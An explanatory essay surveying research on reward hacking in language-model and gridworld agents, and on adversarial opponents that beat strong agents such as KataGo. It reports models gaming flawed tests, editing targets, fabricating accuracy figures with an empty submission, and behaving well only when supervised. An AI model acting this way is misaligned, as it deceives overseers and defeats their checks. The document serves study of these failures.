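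In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models on competition problems. The tests that produced the reward had three loopholes. For example, a program could match any expected answer by returning an object that compares as equal to everything. A solution counted as a hack if it passed at least 80 percent of these tests but less than 10 percent of a complete set.

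Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to write answers to medical questions. A second language model graded each answer against a list of weighted criteria, and the grade was the reward. The researchers checked the grader at regular intervals by calculating

E = Σ wᵢNᵢJᵢ / Σ wᵢNᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of criterion i. Nᵢ is 1 if the grader has started to credit that criterion since the previous check, and Jᵢ is 1 if three stronger models all mark the criterion as unmet. E is therefore the share of newly awarded credit that was undeserved.

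| Task | Measure of exploitation | Result by number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about images | Responses that the judge classed as hacks | 2 billion: 42.6%; 4 billion: 33.2%; 8 billion: 19.1%; 32 billion: 18.3% |
| Programming | Solutions that pass the flawed tests and fail the full set | 1.5 billion: 8%; 7 billion: 48%; 14 billion: 65% |
| Medical answers, weak grader | Undeserved share of new credit (E) | 7, 14 and 32 billion: about 39% at first, rising by about 25 points |

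In the image task, exploitation fell by more than half between 2 and 8 billion parameters and then barely changed. Even the largest model got worse overall, and in 54.9 percent of comparisons the judge scored its response lower than the one it had produced before reinforcement learning. Models of every size did better when the reward also compared the answer with keywords from a reference answer. For the 32-billion-parameter model, this change cut the hacking rate to 11.9 percent and the share of worse responses to 26.4 percent.

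A more detailed reward did not always reduce exploitation. When Yao and colleagues added credit for describing what was visible in the image, again checked by keywords, exploitation rose by two to three points at every model size. A model could earn this credit by naming a few objects without using the image properly. In a separate task with charts, a language model checked the description instead, and the extra credit lowered exploitation from 10.0 to 8.5 percent.

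Beigi and colleagues describe a threshold between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters for the coding models. They tested only three sizes, so the results can't show how sharp the threshold is. Three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from different families all had hacking rates between 45 and 50 percent, so the result is not limited to one family.

In the medical task, a stronger grader helped, but a larger model did not. The weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, often gave full credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, or that covered the right topic without making the required claim. With a stronger grader, the 7-billion-parameter model's undeserved share stayed between 15 and 21 percent and did not rise during training.

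Even with the stronger grader, the criteria left a loophole. Strong judges that used the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges that assessed the answers as a whole preferred the original model's. The trained model covered more of the listed points, but its answers were less accurate and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest this is because most criteria reward including something and few penalise errors.

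### Whether honest work or the exploit comes within reach

The studies may disagree because size has two opposite effects. A larger model can be better able to solve the task as intended, which leaves it less to gain from an exploit, but it can also find exploits that a smaller model would never find. This is an inference from comparing the studies, none of which set out to test it.

Suppose an honest attempt earns the reward with probability h, an attempted exploit earns it with probability e, and the reward is the same either way. Reinforcement learning tends to favour the exploit when e is greater than h. A small coding model might have h = 0.2 and e = 0.05, because it can't write Python well enough to fake equality. A medium-sized one might have h = 0.4 and e = 0.9, and would learn to use the exploit. But refusing every question about an image takes no skill, so e is high even for the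 smallest model, and only h can increase much with size.

If this is right, making honest work harder should increase exploitation even when the exploits stay the same. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested this on 13 language models that could run commands and edit files, using tasks such as analysing logs and speeding up programs. The hard versions of the tasks had more data, tighter limits and stricter checks than the standard ones, but offered the same opportunities to cheat. Honest solutions typically took 23 tool calls on the hard versions and 12 on the standard ones.

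All 13 models cheated more often on the hard versions. The rate rose from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for OpenAI's o3 and from zero to 1.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. The second increase is small enough that it could be chance, but it is unlikely that every model's rate would rise by chance. The models were not being trained during the test, so the result describes their existing behavior, not what further training would teach them.

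In *Countdown-Code*, models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and they could edit both the file containing the problem and the file containing the test. A stronger model, o4-mini, supplied example solutions and occasionally cheated when it couldn't find a correct answer. A 3-billion-parameter model learned through reinforcement learning to change the target to a number it could reach.

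Other results from the same testbed show that size alone does not predict exploitation. Only two of eight models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The other six got better at the arithmetic. The researchers then fine-tuned those six on about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2 percent of which cheated, and repeated the reinforcement learning. This time, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters reached cheating rates of 80 to 90 percent during training, while another with 8 billion still almost never cheated.

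The explanation also fits two of the size comparisons poorly. Yao's simplest reward gave no credit for correct answers, so being able to answer correctly should not have made models refuse less. Yet larger models still refused inappropriately less often. Perhaps their behavior was better to begin with, and training changed it less. In the medical task, a larger model presumably had more medical knowledge, but its undeserved credit grew just as much. This could happen if the grader gave vague answers the same credit as precise ones, since the ability to write a precise answer would then bring no extra reward.

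Greater ability should therefore reduce exploitation only if honest work earns more reward than the exploit, or if the model already prefers honest work and training gives it no reason to change. A small gridworld tests the case where honest work and the exploit earn the same reward.

### Boat Race: two strategies with identical rewards

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of small environments that keep the observed reward separate from a hidden score. One of them, Boat Race, recreates the *CoastRunners* problem. The board printed in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) shows the track as a ring of eight tiles around a wall. Four tiles are plain corners, and the four between them have arrows pointing clockwise. The agent loses 1 point with each step and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the direction of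 its arrow. The hidden score is the number of clockwise moves minus the number of anticlockwise moves.

A boat that sails around the track takes eight steps per lap and enters four arrow tiles. Its reward per step is

(4 × 3 − 8) / 8 = 0.5

A boat can instead move from a corner onto an arrow tile, step back, and repeat. Each cycle takes two steps and enters one arrow tile in the right direction, so its reward per step is

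(3 − 2) / 2 = 0.5

Starting from a corner, both boats receive the same rewards in the same order (+2, −1, +2, −1 and so on), so the observed reward gives no reason to prefer laps, even if the agent discounts later rewards. After the original 100 steps, both boats have 50 points, but the first has a hidden score of 100 and the second has 0.

This loophole is milder than the one in *CoastRunners*, where circling in the lagoon could earn more than racing. But both algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested, A2C and Rainbow, still learned to move back and forth. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), a network trained with PPO on the observed reward also found the exploit by itself. Moving back and forth is presumably easier to discover than a full lap, and an agent that already does it would earn no more reward by switching to laps.

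### Language models on the same board

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) converted the gridworlds to text so that language models could play them. In their first tests, the models received the board drawn in text characters, a list of possible moves and their last few steps. The prompt did not mention a goal or a reward. Episodes lasted 50 steps, so perfect laps would earn an observed reward of 25 and a hidden score of 50, while perfect back-and-forth movement would earn the same observed reward but a hidden score of 0.

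| Agent in Boat Race | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect laps (calculated) | 25 | 50 |
| Perfect back-and-forth (calculated) | 25 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −19.0 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.9 | −9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 6.8 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B before reinforcement learning | −24.2 | −23.1 |
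| Qwen2.5-7B after reinforcement learning | about 22 | about 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B before reinforcement learning | −35.2 | −28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after reinforcement learning | about 22 | about 0 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which reasons at length before each move, sailed almost perfect laps without being told to. A ring of arrows suggests a circuit to anyone who has seen a map or a board game, and the model could have learned that association in pretraining. This is an advantage over A2C and Rainbow, which could learn only from the reward. The model scored 24.1, and the most an agent can earn in 50 steps is 25. The paper gives the maximum observed reward as about 50, but that figure fits the original 100-step episodes.

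Çağatan and Zhao describe GPT-5-mini's behaviour as an exploit, but it looks more like confusion than reward gaming. In one episode, the model began moving between the same two tiles after step 36 and continued even after noting that it was going back and forth. The prompt did not show it a reward, so it had no evidence that this movement earned any. Its average hidden score of 12.7 also amounts to only about a lap and a half.

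GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-235B-Instruct were not exploiting the reward either, since both earned far less of it than a boat that moves back and forth. When the researchers told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, so much of its problem was that it had not been told the goal. Its observed reward also rose, but only to 6.8, so it probably still lacked the skill to follow the track reliably. Letting it reason at greater length without stating the goal had not helped.

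Good hidden scores can also be misleading. In another gridworld, the agent may have to pass through a tile that can switch it off, and the designers don't want it to interfere with the switch. Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score because it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked into it.

### Reinforcement learning keeps the loop and fixes the lava

Çağatan and Zhao's experiment is a better test of exploitation, because their models learned from the observed reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters using GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task and makes the actions in the better ones more likely.

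Models of all four sizes learned to move back and forth in Boat Race. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward rose to about 22, close to the maximum of 25, while the hidden score ended near zero. The hidden score had started well below zero because the untrained models tended to drift anticlockwise. Training improved it, but it levelled off about 50 points below the score for completing laps.

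Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration. In their view, a language model is competent enough to find a rewarding trick immediately, so it never discovers the better strategy. The calculation above suggests that better exploration wouldn't be enough. Even if a model tried a few laps, they would earn the same return under GRPO as moving back and forth, so training wouldn't favor them. By the same reasoning, Qwen3-235B-Thinking might well keep sailing laps under this training, since it already does so and would gain nothing by stopping.

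In a gridworld called Absent Supervisor, the exploit earns more reward than the intended behaviour. The agent can reach its goal by a long path or by a shortcut across a marked tile. A supervisor is present in half of the episodes, and the agent can see when it is. The agent loses 30 points for stepping on the tile if the supervisor is present, but the hidden score subtracts the 30 points either way.

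Suppose reaching the goal earns about 40 points by either path. An agent that always takes the shortcut would average

observed: 40 − ½ × 30 = 25, hidden: 40 − 30 = 10

An agent that takes it only when unsupervised would average

observed: 40, hidden: 40 − ½ × 30 = 25

The trained models came close to these figures. Two of the three runs of the 7-billion-parameter model ended with an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, while the 14-billion-parameter model ended with about 40 and 25, respectively. This suggests that the smaller model ignored the supervisor and the larger one learned to behave well only under supervision. Despite its better hidden score, the larger model apparently still took the shortcut whenever that went unpunished. This is an inference from approximate averages, and Çağatan and Zhao stopped training the larger model before it had fully settled.

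Absent Supervisor also tested several remedies. A prompt that urged the model to explore delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it. Assigning credit to individual steps and showing the model more of its own history did not help. A small bonus for varied output changed nothing, and a larger one made the model incoherent. These failures are unsurprising if the reward as written favours the shortcut, because a model that explores more thoroughly should be more likely to find it.

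The same training worked much better against fragility to perturbations. In the lava gridworld, an agent has to reach a goal without touching the lava, and the designers then move the safe passage by one cell. In 2017, Rainbow and A2C averaged scores of −72.5 and −78.5 after the move, and sometimes ran into the lava or kept bumping into the same wall for the whole episode.

The language models not trained on the gridworlds also did badly, with average scores from −54.7 for Qwen3-235B-Instruct to −6.5 for Qwen3-235B-Thinking. GPT-5-mini averaged −34.1. In two sample episodes, it earned 40 for reaching the goal and −55 for touching lava. If those scores are typical, it succeeded about 22 percent of the time. In the failed episode, it miscounted columns and calculated that it was beneath the gap when it was still beneath the lava. These scores show that reading positions from a grid of characters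 was difficult. They don't measure fragility, because the models had not first learned the version with the lava in its usual place.

After reinforcement learning, models of all four sizes succeeded on the lava task, and their validation scores were close to their training scores. As Leike and colleagues had pointed out, an agent earns more reward by becoming more robust, but not by correcting a flawed reward.

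A third gridworld fits the idea that larger models can find intended solutions that smaller ones miss. The agent has to cross an island without stepping into the water, which ends the episode. The smaller models learned to walk into the water quickly, because a short failure loses fewer points than a long, aimless walk. One of the 14-billion-parameter runs instead learned to reach the goal, which scored far more and came close to the maximum. The other runs of that size did not reach the goal reliably, so even this benefit of size was uncertain.

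### One base model, two kinds of training

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also compares models of equal size with different training. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same 671-billion-parameter architecture and the same pretraining. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers, while R1-Zero went directly to reinforcement learning. On the standard tasks, V3 exploited a loophole in 0.6 percent of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent. The gap appeared in all four families of tasks.

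In one run, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small prediction model. It read the script that would check its submission and saw that the script never opened the model file. It then invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty file. In its written reasoning, it described this as a sensible way to save time.

This comparison is good evidence that the later stages of training matter, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The example answers V3 was trained on may have taught it habits that discourage cheating, and R1-Zero never received that training. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern. The rate was 0.9 percent for GPT-4o and 11.8 percent for o3, which had much more reinforcement learning, but the two models also differ in many other ways.

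Claude Opus 4.5 completed slightly more of the tasks than o3 (88.5 percent compared with 87.9 percent) without exploiting any loopholes on the standard versions. Its training also included reinforcement learning, as part of a broader programme aimed at safe and helpful behaviour, so reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce a high rate of exploitation. All the models in the benchmark date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may have different rates.

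An exploit in this benchmark can still produce a correct answer. In one task, o3 had to search a large log for certain entries, but it found a file meant for the grader that already listed them. It copied the list in two steps instead of the usual eight or so. The answer was correct, so a score based only on correctness would have counted the run as an ordinary success. The exploitation rates therefore measure how often a model takes a forbidden or unintended route, not how far the hidden reward falls.

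Thaman also made cheating harder by changing the environment, including hiding the grader's files, checking each step, and protecting the code that measured results. The average exploitation rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the share of tasks completed barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. Relative to the starting rate, this reduction was larger than any produced by increasing model size in the 2026 comparisons. But these measures block exploits that testers have already seen, and Thaman expects them to become less effective as models find subtler ones.

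## Can an opponent still find weaknesses in agents that are strong on average?

Yes, researchers have trained opponents that beat very strong game-playing programs almost every time, even though the same opponents lose to amateurs. The best-studied example is KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. Its developer and outside researchers have tried several defences, and newly trained opponents got past each of them. But KataGo plays only one game and learned it from scratch, so its failures are evidence about the effect of strength, not of broad training or pretraining. Attacks also work on robot policies built on pretrained models, though this alone doesn't show whether broad training makes an agent harder to attack.

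### Sampling weaknesses and searching for them

Suppose a program blunders in a kind of position that comes up in one ordinary game out of 10,000. A tester who plays 1,000 ordinary games has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing the blunder, and it lowers the program's win rate in such games by at most 0.01 percentage points. But an opponent that can steer play into that kind of position may win every game.

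If V(π, o) is the win rate of policy π against opponent o, ordinary tests estimate the average of V over some collection of opponents. Exploitability instead measures how far the worst case falls below what perfect play would guarantee:

exploitability(π) = V* − minₒ V(π, o)

In a game without draws where the players swap sides equally often, V* is one half, so exploitability can be at most 0.5. Nobody can check every possible opponent in a game as large as Go, but any trained opponent gives a lower bound on a program's exploitability. If the opponent wins 97 percent of its games against the program, the program's exploitability is at least 0.47.

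In an early study of deep reinforcement learning, *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos (2017) found that small image changes designed to mislead an agent were about ten times as effective as random noise. The attacker could alter the agent's input directly, which a rival player or a pedestrian cannot do.

### A blocker that never stands up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) limited the attacker to the actions of an ordinary player. The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained through self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker. A normal blocker won 47 percent of the time. Gleave and colleagues used PPO to train a new blocker against a frozen copy of the runner, with less than 3 percent as many steps as the runner's own training. The new blocker won 86 percent of the time. It never stood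 up but lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The runner lost because it could see the blocker's position. When the researchers hid that position, the runner beat the contorted blocker 99 percent of the time, although it did worse against normal blockers.

Blockers that moved at random or lay limp beat the runner less than 1 percent of the time. A tester who tried only those two would have concluded that the runner could cope with unusual opponents. In a penalty shootout, however, random and limp opponents won 30 to 50 percent of games, so some of these agents were fragile even against opponents that had not been trained to exploit them.

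Training the runner further against the contorted blocker cut the blocker's win rate to about 10 percent. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new blocker against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the original had before. The new blocker lay flat and tripped the runner, so the runner's extra training had at least forced the blocker to physically obstruct it.

These victims were not especially skilled, and greater skill might have protected them. Go was a good place to find out.

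### A ring of stones

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself. It uses a network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning, and it searches through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

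In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent from random weights against frozen copies of KataGo. The opponent learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones that used more search.

The first opponent exploited a scoring technicality. It scattered stones that people would normally count as dead through KataGo's territory. Under the computer rules that KataGo was trained on, those stones cancelled the territory around them, so KataGo lost by passing too early. The opponent won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. It won none of 1,000 games after KataGo was prevented from passing until the result was settled.

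Wang and colleagues then attacked the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new opponent lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small group of the opponent's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures all of it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

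This opponent won all 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo when KataGo used no search, and 97.3 percent when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, which is enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, but KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games with 10 million visits per move, about 2,400 times as many. Search on that scale takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

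Amateurs beat the opponent that beats KataGo. Like the lazy opponent in *Pong*, that opponent makes the game easier for a competent player, so KataGo's loss counts as perturbation fragility. KataGo probably has so little experience of these rings because they are rare in self-play, where misjudging them has almost no effect on its results.

People can use the weakness too. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the opponent's games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. They even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a professional practically unbeatable. By contrast, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, won a July 2026 match against KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone advantage, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).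 Shin had said beforehand that "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*).

The attack also works against other programs, but people have used it more successfully than the trained opponent. Without retraining, Wang and colleagues' opponent won only 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, because its moves were still based on the replies KataGo would make. People who understood the idea could adapt, and have used it to beat both programs as well as FineArt and Sai.

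### Three defences and what beat them

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to train away a weakness that novices can learn to avoid.

KataGo's developer had already tried one of these defenses. From December 2022, a small share of self-play games (0.08 percent at first) started from positions containing such rings. The original attack soon stopped working. Tseng and colleagues then resumed training the attacker against the improved networks, and it began winning again with larger, differently shaped rings. They also found a new "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones as if it could recapture, although a rule against repeating positions forbids this.

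For the next defence, they ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo partly against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the new KataGo. The final KataGo rarely lost to any attacker from earlier rounds.

The remaining defence was to use a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network gradually combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it misevaluates a ring that spans the board. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

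| Defended program | New opponent | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final attacker of the series | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
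| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The defences did help. After nine rounds, the separately trained attacker could hardly win once KataGo searched deeply, whereas the original attack on the undefended program had quickly carried over to deeper search. But the attacker that won 81 percent at 512 visits had used less than 5 percent as much computing as the program it beat. People find the rings in these attacks much alike and about equally easy to deal with. The networks seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning what the rings have in common.

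The transformer result rules out convolution as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program trains only against opponents that share its weaknesses. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would resist the attack, and theirs was far weaker than KataGo with the same amount of search. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits, while Tseng and colleagues put KataGo's superhuman threshold at 64 visits.

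Mixing convolutional and transformer layers may make a Go network less vulnerable to the ring attack. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated the two kinds of layer, and the estimated chance that the attack would succeed fell from 70.44 to 23.91 percent. But they measured this on 24 recorded games from the original attack, and no new opponent trained against their network. KataGo's own defences had also looked good against old attacks. KataGo has since released transformer networks, which misread complicated fights less often, according to AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*. That doesn't show whether they misread rings less often, which would need to be tested with a newly trained attacker.

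### Training against more than one's own copy

If self-play causes these weaknesses, other training methods might do better, but the evidence is mixed. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) describes Solly, an agent that learned the bluffing game Liar's Poker through a form of self-play designed to approach unexploitable play. In a small three-player game, opponents trained specifically against Solly won about 1.0 units per round against an early version but only about 0.25 against later versions. Solly became harder to exploit as it improved, although a stronger attacker might have won more.

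*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several methods for two-player games, including ones that train against a population of rivals. The resulting policies were mostly harder to exploit than one trained by ordinary single-player PPO. But a new PPO opponent, trained until it stopped improving, won more than half its games against every one of them.

Training an attacker and a defender together has given encouraging results for pretrained language models. *GPT-Red* (2026) did this for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model reads. The defender's resistance rose almost steadily on tests not used in training. The Go experiments suggest a harder test, which is to freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it.

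### Generalist agents and printed patches

An agent that is strong on average can therefore still lose to an opponent that looks for its weaknesses. Training on many games might help, because the agent could have met something like the ring in another game, but it might also give an attacker more situations to search. The XLand agents would suit a test of this, since they already play against others. Researchers could freeze one, train an opponent solely to beat it at hide and seek, and repeat the attack on an agent trained only on that game.

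Most attacks on robot policies change what the robot sees. The attacker optimises a patch, a printed pattern that can be placed in the scene, to disrupt the robot's movements. This is a stricter test than randomly moving the camera or changing the lighting, because the attacker keeps adjusting the pattern until the policy fails. According to *One Patch, Many Policies* (2026), existing attacks can disrupt a task or steer a robot towards movements the attacker has chosen. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites other attacks that make the robot freeze.

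Pretraining on web images and text has therefore not made these policies immune to attack. To find out whether it makes attacks succeed less often, researchers would have to run the same attacker, with the same budget, against a generalist and a specialist that perform equally well under normal conditions. If they tested only the generalist, a high attack success rate could mean that breadth doesn't help, or that a specialist would have done even worse.

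Vision-based generalists may be hard to defend, for two reasons. First, an attacker may benefit from controlling more of what the victim observes. Gleave and colleagues found that their attack worked less well between four-legged robots, where the attacker controlled 15 of the numbers the victim observed, than between humanoids, where it controlled 24. Four-legged robots are also harder to topple, which may explain some of the difference. But if controlling more numbers does help, camera images could make attacks easier, because each contains many thousands. Second, if many robot policies use the same pretrained image encoder, a patch that confuses one may confuse the rest.

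### How much access does an attacker need?

One could argue that these attacks need conditions an attacker will rarely have. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position, though they did not use its weights, and they attacked a version that never changed. Training the ring attack took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. The blocker needed 20 million training steps, which would take 46 days of nonstop practice against a physical robot at five steps a second.

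The history of KataGo partly supports this reply. People had used the program widely since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. Finding a weakness without a copy of the agent seems hard.

Using a weakness that somebody else has found is much easier than finding one. The expert who beat the public bot needed only game records, and the bot's operators had given the researchers no access to it. An attacker can also practise on a similar system. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) found that misleading images made for one Atari agent also disrupted others trained on the same game, and *One Patch, Many Policies* describes the same approach for robots. OpenVLA's weights are public, so anyone can attack a copy in private for as long as they like.

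Searching for weaknesses may also become easier. MADRID, a method in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), looks for situations in which an agent fails, and it does so without training an attacker. It still has to run the agent many times, so restricting access to the agent would slow it down.

Restricting access therefore protects an agent mainly until someone finds the first working attack. After that, the agent's ability to change matters more. KataGo keeps no memory of earlier games and will lose to the same ring again, while a person would probably become suspicious after a loss or two. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defender while the attacker is still learning. An agent that adapts in context might do some of this by itself if its training had included opponents who set traps.
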